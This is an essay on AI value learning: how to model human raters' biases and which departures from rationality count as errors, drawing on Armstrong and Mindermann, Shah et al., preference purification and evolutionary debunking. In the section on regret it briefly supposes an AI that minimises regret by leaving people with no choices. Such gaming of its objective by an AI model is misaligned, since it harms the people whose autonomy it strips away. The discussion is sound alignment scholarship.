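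The model's coding and decoding steps are fixed. Its free parameters are each item's value v, the distribution of values the rater expects, and the noise levels. The error is the gap between v and the rating, and setting the coding noise σ to zero removes the part caused by imprecise coding. Designers who compare hurried ratings with careful ones could use the model to describe how the two should differ, instead of assuming the careful ratings are correct.

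But v is only what past experience has made the item worth to the person. If advertising has given someone a craving for crisps, that craving is part of v. The model can therefore correct mistakes people make in reporting their values, but it can't show whether the values themselves are mistaken. The evidence also comes from volunteers aged 19 to 37 rating food, which is very different from rating what an AI should do.

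### Moral and affective models

Many of the judgements an AI would need to learn concern other people's welfare. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model these with a utility function that contains other people's utilities. If W(i) is the welfare of person i, then a person who cares about others has the utility

U(i) = (1 − γ) × W(i) + γ × Σ α(i,j) × W(j)

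where the sum runs over everyone else. The parameter γ sets how much the person cares about others in general, and α(i,j) sets how much they care about j in particular.

A separate α for every pair of people would be impossible to learn, so the model derives each one from a few general principles. A person gives some weight to themselves, family, members of their group, everybody, people with whom they exchange favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. The α for an individual is the sum of the weights of the principles that apply, plus a term for personal attachments that no principle explains.

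Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.6 to herself, 0.2 to family, 0.1 to her group and 0.1 to everybody, so that γ is 0.4. She can keep 10 units of welfare or give them up so that another person gains 50. Keeping them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Her brother counts as family, as a member of her group and as a person, so his α is 0.4, and helping him is worth 0.4 × 0.4 × 50 = 8. For a stranger from another group, α is 0.1 and helping is worth only 2. The Boltzmann rule turns these utilities into choice probabilities, so she will usually help her brother and usually refuse the stranger.

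The model can then predict how she would treat a cousin it has never seen her meet, because the family weight already covers him. It also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so observing one person helps it estimate another's weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in simulation, with a learner that observed up to 2,000 decisions in a population of 20 agents. The learner quickly learned the weights of its own relatives and group members, whom it saw most often, but remained very uncertain about the other group. An AI trained mostly on raters from one society could have the same difficulty.

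The model's main limitation for the proposal is that it doesn't represent systematic errors in human judgement. It treats any preference for a brother over a stranger, however large, as a value. As Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out, some societies see preferential treatment of relatives as an obligation and others see it as corruption. Designers from a society that sees it as corruption would want to move part of the weight on family to the error parameters, but they couldn't determine how much from the model or the data.

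The model also allows people's weights to change. People move towards the values of those they care about, and they adjust their principles to fit their attachments. For example, someone who becomes fond of one outsider may come to value that outsider's whole group more. If this is right, value parameters estimated from a single round of ratings will go out of date.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects to using utility functions to describe values. A utility function represents what someone chooses but not what goes on inside them. For example, in one test, young children could point to a tray with two treats or a tray with five, knowing they would get the other one. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five treats and got two. A model built from their choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats. Adults have similar conflicts, as when a drug user wants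 the drug and also wants not to want it.

Sotala suggests that values are concepts that have acquired positive or negative feeling, or *affect*, because they group situations that brought reward or punishment. The feeling depends on the person's state, spreads to related concepts, and can remain after the original reward has gone. Someone who was attacked on a particular street may feel afraid just thinking about walking there. To learn a person's values, an AI would identify what the person finds rewarding, map the feeling attached to each concept, and use the map to rank outcomes.

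Sotala's proposal separates values from errors using a distinction from brain research between *liking* something and *wanting* it. Either can occur without the other. He counts liking as the better guide to values, since wanting without liking looks more like a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture based on intuition. He also admits that his framework is not specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. Designers can't yet fit the framework to ratings, because it has no equations linking feelings to judgements.

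de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, has a related complaint, with a formula to go with it. People value many things because of what they lead to, and a plain utility function doesn't record these connections. He proposes that the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to someone and staying healthy is worth 0. She believes a vaccination would reduce her risk from 20% to 5%, and the injection itself is worth −2 because it hurts. The vaccination reduces her expected loss from 20 to 5, so its value to her is 15 − 2 = 13.

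The formula could let an AI work out how people value things they have never judged. We can tell that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom without seeing him run from one, because he presumably values his health. The formula also represents false beliefs separately from values. If the woman thinks the vaccine doesn't work, she will value it at −2, and a corrected model could replace her belief while keeping her fear of flu. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should do this, and asks whether it should help someone who smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking is harmless. His argument is philosophical and he reports no experiment. Applying it would require a model of everything a person believes about causes and effects.

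### Large networks trained on behaviour

Designers could also avoid formulas and train a large network to predict what people do. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present such a network as a foundation model of human cognition, meaning a general model that others can adapt to many tasks. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a large dataset of people's behaviour in psychological experiments. On a set of tests they designed, the resulting model predicts human behaviour very well across different tasks.

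Critics dispute what this success means. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts many human decisions but objects to treating this as a sign that it works like the human mind, since very different processes can produce the same outputs. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition, so its predictions aren't an explanation.

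This dispute matters for the proposal because correcting a model requires access to the mechanism, or at least to a part of the model that represents the error. Like a reward model in RLHF, Centaur has no separate error parameters for designers to reset. They could still use it in place of human raters when they test other models. If a formula with five parameters predicts ratings almost as well as Centaur does, it has probably captured most of the regularities in those ratings. A large gap would mean the formula had missed something, perhaps a bias the designers hadn't thought of.

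### Writing the biases in or learning them

Designers can correct the named biases but have to list them first, whereas using neural networks avoids the list but leaves designers nothing to correct. Shah and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both. They kept a person's reward function separate from the *planner*, the procedure that turns rewards into actions, and used a neural network to learn the planner from data. The planner would then contain all the biases, including any that nobody had named, so designers could keep the reward function and use it with a better planner.

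Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a person's planner and reward function can't both be learned from behaviour without further assumptions. A planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the observed behaviour fits that behaviour perfectly, whatever the reward function. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and they add one of two other assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

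Algorithm 1 assumes that the designers know what the person wants in some of the tasks. It trains the planner network on those tasks to learn the person's biases. It then freezes the planner and searches, in the remaining tasks, for the rewards that would make this planner produce the person's behaviour.

Algorithm 2 works without known rewards and assumes the person is close to optimal. It first trains the planner network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then uses it to make a first guess at the person's rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour. Because the planner starts from optimal behaviour, the adjustment should add the person's biases to it without changing it entirely.

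Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated people, or demonstrators, in 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. One demonstrator was optimal. The others were a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one who saw only nearby rewards, and an overconfident and an underconfident one, who misjudged how likely their moves were to succeed. Each also had a version with random noise in its choices, which made twelve in all. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, and Algorithm 1 also had the true rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rest. The researchers then had an optimal planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected.

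Shah and colleagues compared the two algorithms with networks that had learned to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann demonstrator, which are the usual assumptions. They also tried an exact planner, which calculates the best route directly, without a neural network. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner led to 98.1% of the maximum reward and Algorithm 1 to 86.9%. From this they conclude that learning the biases helps, but that the inaccuracy of a neural planner reduces the reward by more than the learning increases it.

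Their full results are more mixed. The first two columns below average six demonstrators each.

| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann person | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Algorithm 1 | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Algorithm 2 | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

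The exact planner does best when the demonstrators make no random slips, even if they have systematic biases. This is partly because, as Shah explained to Filan, the task mostly depends on finding the square with the highest reward, and a biased demonstrator who eventually gets there reveals which square it is. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner does about as badly as the network that assumes an optimal person, probably because both treat random slips as preferences. Over all twelve demonstrators, both learning algorithms do better than the exact planner. The paper's conclusion about the drawbacks of neural planners therefore holds for people who hardly ever make random slips, which real raters make often.

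Another result shows that a model can predict behaviour well and still infer the wrong values. When Shah and colleagues removed the starting point from Algorithm 2, so that nothing tied the planner to sensible behaviour, the inferred rewards led to only about 3% of the maximum reward. Yet this version predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids better than any other, getting 72% right. The exact planner predicted only 26% correctly but recovered nearly all of the reward. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because a square often has several equally good moves, but a designer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that inferred the worst rewards.

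The experiments involved no real people, and they are now seven years old. Shah and colleagues expected better neural planners to reduce the loss in performance they had measured. Neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so that measurement is a poor guide to how much a current network would lose. Better networks still need an assumption that ties behaviour to rewards, however, because that need comes from the theorem. Alanqary and colleagues instead wrote the mistakes into their model by hand. It did better than a Boltzmann model, but they didn't compare it with a learned planner. By 2020, Shah himself was less concerned with whether an AI can learn human biases from behaviour, though he told Filan that it will have to account for them at some point.

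### Matching the form to the task

Noisy rationality is a sensible choice when raters' mistakes are mostly random and the AI's decisions will resemble the cases they rated. It needs no theory of bias, and designers can fit it to the comparisons that companies already collect for RLHF. Named biases are better when there is independent evidence for a particular error, as there is for hyperbolic discounting, and the task is narrow enough that a short list covers most errors. If people give ratings quickly or on a fixed scale, a model of the act of rating can remove distortions that would be misread as preferences under the other forms. The recursive utility model suits questions about who should benefit, and de Font-Reaulx's formula is most attractive where the AI will meet situations that nobody has rated. A learned planner makes sense only if designers know what people want in some of the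 tasks, or are willing to assume that people are nearly optimal.

These forms can also be combined. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between flexible learning and known human biases. In the teacher's case, a neural network could learn to judge the quality of an argument from her marks, since nobody can write a formula for it, while neatness would keep its own parameter e. But the network might also learn to reward neatness, and setting e to zero would then remove only part of the bonus. The designers could prevent this by giving the network typed copies of the essays and using a separate neatness score only in the term with e. Most biases are harder to separate from the thing being judged. Confident wording, for example, is part of an answer's text, and removing it would change the answer.

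## Deciding which departures are errors

Designers can reset a parameter to correct an error only after they have decided that it represents one. They couldn't tell from the teacher's marks whether her bonus for neatness was a bias or a deliberate reward for courtesy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that all behaviour is ambiguous in this way, so designers need a standard from outside the data. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have suggested several, and each settles some cases much better than others.

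### One choice and three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann, like Shah and colleagues, divide a person into a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. In the general formula, the reward function corresponds to the value parameters, and the planner to f and the error parameters. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with someone's behaviour if the planner, given those rewards, produces exactly that behaviour.

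Suppose Maria always picks tea over coffee. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What Maria would like to be given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

In the middle row, Maria hates tea and always does the opposite of what would please her. An AI acting on this assumption would take away her tea. In the last row, she follows a fixed rule and doesn't care what she drinks.

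Watching Maria for longer doesn't help, because each pair of planner and reward function can be extended to fit whatever else she does. Some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is harmless, such as whether the same constant has been added to every reward, and more can disappear if an AI watches an ideally rational person in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains even if the AI already knows what Maria would do in every possible situation, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is also why predictive accuracy can't guide the choice of an error model, as Christiano argued.

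The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by regret, the gap between the reward an AI's actions earn and the most it could have earned. Using an earlier result, they show that whatever the AI does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest regret possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and an AI could do the same with explanations of Maria. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Their argument has four steps:

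1. No compatible pair is much simpler than the behaviour itself. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so a short program for the pair is nearly a short program for the behaviour too.
2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. Given a program for everything Maria does, one extra line creates a planner that ignores rewards and runs the program. Another line creates a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Maria actually does and 0 to everything else, which suits a planner that takes the highest reward. On that account, if she misses her bus, she wanted to miss it.
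3. Every compatible pair has a mirror image of about the same complexity, in which the rewards have the opposite sign and the planner seeks the lowest reward. Simplicity can't tell a person's values from their exact opposite.
4. The pair that most people would accept is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it also has to record which of Maria's habits are mistakes, and how large each mistake is.

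Suppose the shortest program for Maria's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long. An absurd pair might need 1,000,100 bits and a sensible one 1,050,000. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit, so the absurd pair starts out 2^49,900 times as probable as the sensible one. No observation can reduce this ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

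The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about how people judge rationality. Americans and Indians give systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People within one culture disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore contains information about the person judging as well as about Maria. The first three steps are firmer, but they assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible pair, but only if they already knew that pair.

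Other definitions of simplicity don't help much. If an AI also counts running time, a planner that ignores rewards is still only about as complex as the behaviour. If it requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, it can split Maria's life into two kinds of situation and use one absurd explanation for each.

The theorem is less damaging to the proposal than it may appear, because designers who write f by hand never include a planner that seeks the lowest reward. Excluding that planner is a normative assumption, but nobody will object to it. The designers still have to answer questions that people do argue about, like whether neatness deserves marks. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few assumptions about planners and rewards, the rest can be learned from data. A year earlier, Stuart Armstrong's *What does an imperfect agent want?* (2016) had described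 an approach much like the proposal, called "modelled irrationality", in which designers would flag particular biases as irrational and tell the AI how to correct for them. He thought that an automated version might be the best way to establish what people want.

### Inner workings and labelled examples

An AI might learn more by looking inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds the other two tens. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and trust the odds, or she may want to lose to flatter Bob and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the names in the code mean what they appear to mean, and a brain has no such names. Armstrong has since said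 that even complete physical knowledge of a person would not determine their goals without some interpretation.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this makes the problem sound harder than it is. He compares it to a new factory worker following an experienced colleague who keeps saying that a machine is "flooping" and hitting it. After enough examples, the new worker learns that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and has a loose belt or a gear out of place. Neither worker could define the word exactly, and some cases remain unclear. In the same way, people could label examples of someone who wants to take a walk or wants to be accepted, and eventually give an AI a general concept of wanting. The theorem doesn't surprise Byrnes, because people were never agents pursuing a reward function, so there is no best way to describe them as if they were. He thinks the theorem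 doesn't prevent an AI from building a predictive model of people and then learning which parts of the model people label "this is human motivation".

This is a good reply to anyone who takes the theorem to mean that machines can't learn what people want. The theorem's main point still holds, though, because the labels are a normative assumption. They come from people's interpretations of one another, and Byrnes's method works to the extent that people agree about them. People nearly always agree about tea and walks, but they will agree much less about whether the teacher wants to reward neatness.

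### Regret and endorsement

People often criticise their own choices, and designers could use this as evidence that those choices were errors. Armstrong examines the idea in *Normative assumptions*, a forum post about regret in the everyday sense. Since no observation can show that a normative assumption is correct, he thinks designers have to ask whether it gives a good definition of what people value.

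In one example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. As behaviour alone, these statements are just sounds the person makes in two situations. If designers assume that expressions of regret are accurate, they can conclude that the person prefers the sword, but not that the person is rational. The person might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that the truth always comes out. To rule this out, designers can let the person do things that make the sword more likely. If the person repeatedly tries to get the sword and then says they wanted it, the rational explanation is simpler than one with a separate fault for each kind of act. Simplicity helps here because the assumption about regret has already excluded most of the absurd explanations.

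Regret is especially useful because it can separate bad decisions from bad luck. Someone who says "I knew it was wrong when I did it" is criticising their choice, while someone who says "I wish it hadn't rained" is not. But whether regret is sincere depends on the setting, just as thanking an elderly relative for an unwanted present doesn't express a preference for it. One commenter on the post imagines a "hyperregret disorder" in which someone regrets every choice, so their regret carries no information. Armstrong also warns that designers who relied on regret alone might create an AI that just minimises regret. An AI could do this by leaving people with no choices to regret.

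Designers could also ask people directly whether they endorse their judgements, for example by showing the teacher the pattern in her marks. A companion post, also called *Normative assumptions*, points out that such answers are hard to rely on because people lie and have biases. Designers might train the AI to discount lies and half-truths using labelled examples, but the labels would also come from people and have biases of their own. Even the order of questions can change what people say about their values.

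Armstrong suggests that designers first choose the emotions and personal narratives that seem important to people and train an AI to recognise them. The AI would then use these categories to interpret people's answers and ask further questions. He expects this to be more stable than letting the AI invent its own categories, but he reports no test of it. In the teacher's case, asking directly is probably enough, but it is much less reliable when people have a reason to give the respectable answer, as with the child who has leukaemia.

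### Consistency

A standard based on contradictions between choices doesn't require people to understand or admit their mistakes. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. The usual argument for this rule is the *money pump*. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a dollar to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. They would then have C again but be three dollars poorer.

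Applying the rule requires deciding which differences between situations matter, because choices conflict only if the situations are the same in every way that matters. Armstrong prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody considers this irrational, because what people want to eat depends on the time of day. He concludes that rationality is largely a theory about what shouldn't matter. One commenter adds that even falling for a money pump doesn't by itself show that someone is making a mistake, since they might enjoy going round in circles and be willing to pay for it. Designers would need to know what people care about before they could call this a mistake, but that is what they were trying to learn.

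Some consistency rules are also disputed. In one well-known problem, people choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain $500,000. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and many take the chance at the larger prize. In each problem, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $500,000 in the first problem and nothing in the second. The problems are otherwise identical. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, requires people to ignore the shared outcome, so the two choices conflict. But when psychologists asked people which choices were rational, people disagreed, and some changed their answer after hearing arguments for the other side.

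Even where everyone accepts the rule, a contradiction shows only that at least one choice is wrong. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate this with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various amounts of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it, valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference seems irrational, but the result doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high.

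### Purified preferences

Economists faced this problem before AI researchers did. They have traditionally judged policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, but results like the mug experiment suggest that some preferences are mistakes. Many behavioural economists therefore try to work out what a person would have preferred without the mistakes, an approach called *preference purification*. This is like the proposal's correction step, except that it corrects choices instead of ratings.

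The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a cautious version. They separate the objects a person chooses between from the *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that affect the choice without changing the objects. They then rely only on preferences that stay the same when the ancillary conditions change. Suppose one person values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. In both cases she prefers the mug to $2 and $9 to the mug. At $5 her choice depends on whether she is choosing or selling, so their method records no preference. Designers who used it wouldn't have to decide which valuation was wrong, but their corrected model would include no preference at prices between the two. They would also have to decide which conditions are ancillary, which again means deciding what shouldn't matter.

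Other economists have built a bolder version for doctors and other professionals who make decisions for clients. They first fit prospect theory, a model in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains and people distort probabilities. Then they put the client's utilities into expected utility theory, which has neither feature. This is very close to resetting error parameters. For the mug, such a model might explain the difference by giving losses about 2.3 times the weight of gains. Resetting that weight to 1 would lower the selling price to $3.12. The method gives an answer because its designers decided that the extra weight on losses is an error. Someone who thinks that giving up a possession is a real loss would disagree, and the students' choices can't show who is right.

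Infante and colleagues object to the whole approach because, they argue, purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent supposedly has consistent preferences that the shell distorts, but nobody offers a psychological theory of how this agent works or evidence that it exists. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and it is reasonable to assume that they wanted to pay less. Price ranks the tariffs independently of anyone's psychology, but there is no such ranking for a choice between a mug and a chocolate bar.

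The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for it, but sometimes has one anyway and immediately regrets it. From these facts, we can conclude that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, without supposing that there is a perfectly rational mechanism inside her. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues accept that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised. A later defence builds on his argument by defining purified preferences as those a person would have if all her attitudes were consistent with one another, a definition that requires no claim about how her mind produces preferences.

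For the corrected model, Hausman seems right about the inner agent. Setting the teacher's e to zero is a calculation that doesn't require anyone to believe a fairer teacher lives inside her. But Infante and colleagues' objection still matters when designers justify the result. Designers can't say that the corrected mark is what she "really" thinks unless something else she says or does supports it. Hausman's example is persuasive because it has such support in the woman's concern for her health, her knowledge and her regret. The mug example has none of these, and a person could consistently hold either price.

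### Full information and long reflection

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" in public policy, use a more demanding test, which counts a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Similarly, *ideal-advisor theories* in philosophy hold that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want for them as they actually are. These theories specify the actual person because the ideal version might have different needs. For example, someone who knew everything would not need an encyclopedia but would probably still want their ignorant self to own one.

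This standard handles factual mistakes well. The woman in de Font-Reaulx's example who thinks the vaccine doesn't work would get vaccinated if she knew the facts. The standard also explains why designers can trust careful ratings more than hurried ones.

Philosophers have raised several objections. Full information about a life might include knowing what it is like to live it. To compare life in a convent with life as a touring musician, the advisor would need to know what each is like, but years in a convent might change how the music sounds to her. There may be no single point of view from which someone can appreciate every life equally well. The advisor could also be so different from the actual person that it is unclear why the advisor's preferences should count. And information doesn't always settle the question, since the student with the mug already knows everything relevant about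 it.

Long reflection has a related problem, because its result may depend on how the reflection proceeds. People changed their minds about the $500,000 gamble after hearing an argument, and they might have changed them back after another. In Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, the best-known proposal of this kind for AI, an AI would predict what humanity would want after learning more, thinking better and growing closer together, and then act on whatever those wishes had in common. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post by Roger Dearnaley, questions whether this process would settle on a result, and whether that result would be unique. Nobody has the computing power to find out. Designers would also have to choose which changes count as improvements, and someone who thinks faster or has more self-control is not obviously a better judge of what is worth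 wanting.

### Evolution as a standard

Dearnaley instead looks for a scientific definition. On his account, human values are the evolved tendencies that lead people to prefer some outcomes to others, including both personal desires and the shared moral intuitions that allow groups to cooperate. He wants a theory of these tendencies to explain when people's judgements go wrong. Evolutionary psychology offers one candidate explanation, a *mismatch* between evolved tendencies and present conditions. For example, people evolved to love sugar when it was scarce, and the same love causes diabetes now that sugar is cheap. Mismatch also suggests looking for errors in situations unlike those in which people evolved, and AI will probably create many such situations.

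The account isn't meant to rank every possible outcome. People's evolved intuitions are clearly against killing everyone and in favour of fairness, but they offer little guidance about the moons of Jupiter. The account therefore covers less than a utility function does, and is arguably more realistic. Dearnaley admits that evolutionary psychology is immature and that many of its hypotheses are closer to plausible stories than to tested results.

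The greater difficulty is that an evolutionary explanation of a desire doesn't show whether the desire is an error. We call eating too much sugar a mistake mainly because people also want to be healthy, not because it reduces their reproductive success. Christiano denies that human goals are evolution's goals, as do Armstrong and Mindermann, and Dearnaley doesn't want an AI to maximise reproductive success. For desires that no longer suit people's surroundings, he resorts to something like Yudkowsky's proposal, with limits on how far the AI should extrapolate. The evolutionary standard can therefore identify possible errors, but reflection is still needed to judge whether they are errors. One commenter raises the concern that people also evolved to favour their own tribe and to seek power. Dearnaley answers that evolved fairness covers everyone in a person's society, which now includes all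 of humanity. But a tendency that evolved in small groups doesn't obviously extend to eight billion people, and his answer looks more like a moral choice than a biological finding.

Other philosophers use evolution to argue in the opposite direction. In an *evolutionary debunking argument*, they claim that natural selection shaped a value for reasons unrelated to whether it was right, so we have less reason to trust it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain this with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns they took the pill shouldn't conclude that the belief is false, but they have lost their justification for holding it. Some debunking arguments apply to all moral values, and others only to particular ones, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

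Dearnaley's definition of human values includes evolved intuitions, while a debunker may treat an intuition's evolutionary origin as a reason to discard it. Dale and Saad argue that nobody who wants to give an AI human values can ignore debunking arguments, even if the aim is only to follow people's preferences, though they do not claim that the arguments succeed. Suppose the standard is what people would think with full information. A belief such as "wasting food is always wrong" fails that standard if learning where it came from would lead someone to give it up.

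Dale and Saad also recommend caution in acting on such arguments. An AI that changes its values too little can usually be corrected later, but a powerful AI that wrongly discards an important value may do irreversible harm. Designers of a corrected model could apply the same caution by leaving a disputed parameter alone until there is strong support for resetting it.

### Anchoring and harm by omission

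Whether a departure counts as an error can depend heavily on the standard used. *Anchoring* is the tendency for an irrelevant number to affect a later judgement. In a well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for various goods varied with the last digits of their social security numbers. Hardly anyone defends this. People don't endorse paying more because of a random number, they value the same item inconsistently, and the number is a clear example of an ancillary condition. Fully informed people would also know that the number is irrelevant. On an evolutionary account, anchoring might be a sensible habit applied in the wrong setting, since numbers that come up in conversation are often informative.

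The agreement depends on the details, though. Armstrong imagines a seller who insults some customers and compliments others, and guesses that people would pay more after a compliment. If the encounter is broadcast, paying less after an insult seems perfectly rational to him. He places paying less after a private insult somewhere between that and being swayed by a random number. Something other than the product changes the price in all of these cases, but we call only the influence of the random number a bias, because we think it can't be worth money the way feelings and reputation can.

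Agreeing that anchoring is an error doesn't determine its size either. Armstrong and Mindermann ask why it appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and whether anyone can measure it in a single person. There is also the question of what to put in its place. Suppose someone offers $12 for a box of chocolates after seeing the number 20, and $20 after seeing the number 80. One model adds a fixed amount to the offer for each unit of the number:

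offer = v + e × number

This gives e = 0.133 and v = $9.33. Another model treats the offer as a compromise between the person's own valuation and the number:

offer = (1 − e) × v + e × number

Here e is again 0.133, but v is $10.77. Both models fit the two offers perfectly and treat e as an error, but setting e to zero gives a different corrected price in each model. Designers could ask people who haven't seen a number, but those people may be influenced by the last price they saw in a shop.

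The preference for harm by omission over harm by action is much more controversial. Suppose a disease will kill 10 out of every 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5 out of 10,000 through side effects. Some parents would refuse the vaccine because they would feel responsible for a death it caused. Psychologists often call this *omission bias*. Many moral philosophers, however, think there is a real difference between killing and letting die, and the law usually treats the two differently. A simple model counts each death caused by an action as 1 + e deaths:

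badness = deaths from omission + (1 + e) × deaths from action

Refusing the vaccine makes sense in this model if 5 × (1 + e) is more than 10, so a parent who refuses has an e greater than 1. If designers reset e to zero, the corrected model will recommend the vaccine. It will also recommend killing one person to save two in cases where most people would be horrified.

None of the standards settles whether e is an error:

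- **Regret and endorsement:** Some parents change their minds when they see the numbers, and others stand by their refusal. A parent whose child dies may regret either decision.
- **Consistency:** A parent who always gives extra weight to deaths caused by an action is perfectly consistent. The choices conflict only if designers assume that the number of deaths is all that matters.
- **Purified preferences:** The distinction between acting and not acting is either an ancillary condition or part of the outcome, and economists would have to decide which before they could apply Bernheim and Rangel's method.
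- **Full information and reflection:** Philosophers have thought about the distinction carefully for decades and still disagree.
- **Evolution:** Dearnaley's definition would include the intuition if most people share it. Dale and Saad cite an argument by Joshua Greene that *deontological* values, which judge acts by rules and duties as well as by their results, are less justified than values that look only at results.

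Designers have to make a moral choice here, and they should at least make it openly. They could also keep both versions of the model and act only where the two agree. Dale and Saad suggest a similar "parliament" of AIs that hold different moral and philosophical views and can act only when most or all of them agree. This would prevent many drastic errors, but an AI that does nothing whenever its models disagree is already treating harm by omission as the lesser evil. Dale and Saad acknowledge that their approach loses much of its appeal where inaction is itself dangerous, as it is on a motorway.

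### Values without a utility function

All of these standards assume that there is something to recover once the errors are gone. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that it is a utility function. They argue that people don't have a ready-made ranking of outcomes, and instead construct preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, beauty or health when they have to choose. Like de Font-Reaulx, they object that a utility function leaves out why people prefer what they do.

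Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common measure. Someone might choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. If they were equal, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly better flat, would settle the choice, but it may not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences, and they agree with decision theorists who hold that rationality doesn't require people to rank every pair of options. If that is right, a corrected model that fills every gap by scoring the options adds preferences that the person never had.

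Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept modelling mistakes, and recommend treating many biases as *resource-rational*, meaning that they result from using limited time, attention and memory well. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. This would give designers a principle for predicting errors instead of a list of them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may avoid the ambiguity that a preference for short programs can't resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this kind of analysis to be extremely difficult in practice, partly because explaining a bias as the best choice in an ancestral environment may involve assuming that people want what evolution favours. Assuming that people use their limited resources well is also a normative choice, though a more plausible one than a preference for short programs.

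Defenders of the proposal can accept much of this criticism, because the proposal in the LessWrong thread was for a model of how people evaluate things, which need not be a single utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide a decision into three stages that would give such a model its basic structure. A person evaluates the options separately by each relevant value, weighs these evaluations against one another as far as possible, and then decides. Errors can enter at any stage. A false belief about poverty in the democratic country would distort the evaluation, and a bad mood might distort the weighing. Designers could correct both errors and still leave the final comparison open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that people are usually willing to weigh their values against one another within a particular task, so an ordinary utility function may be good enough for marking essays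 or choosing a route.

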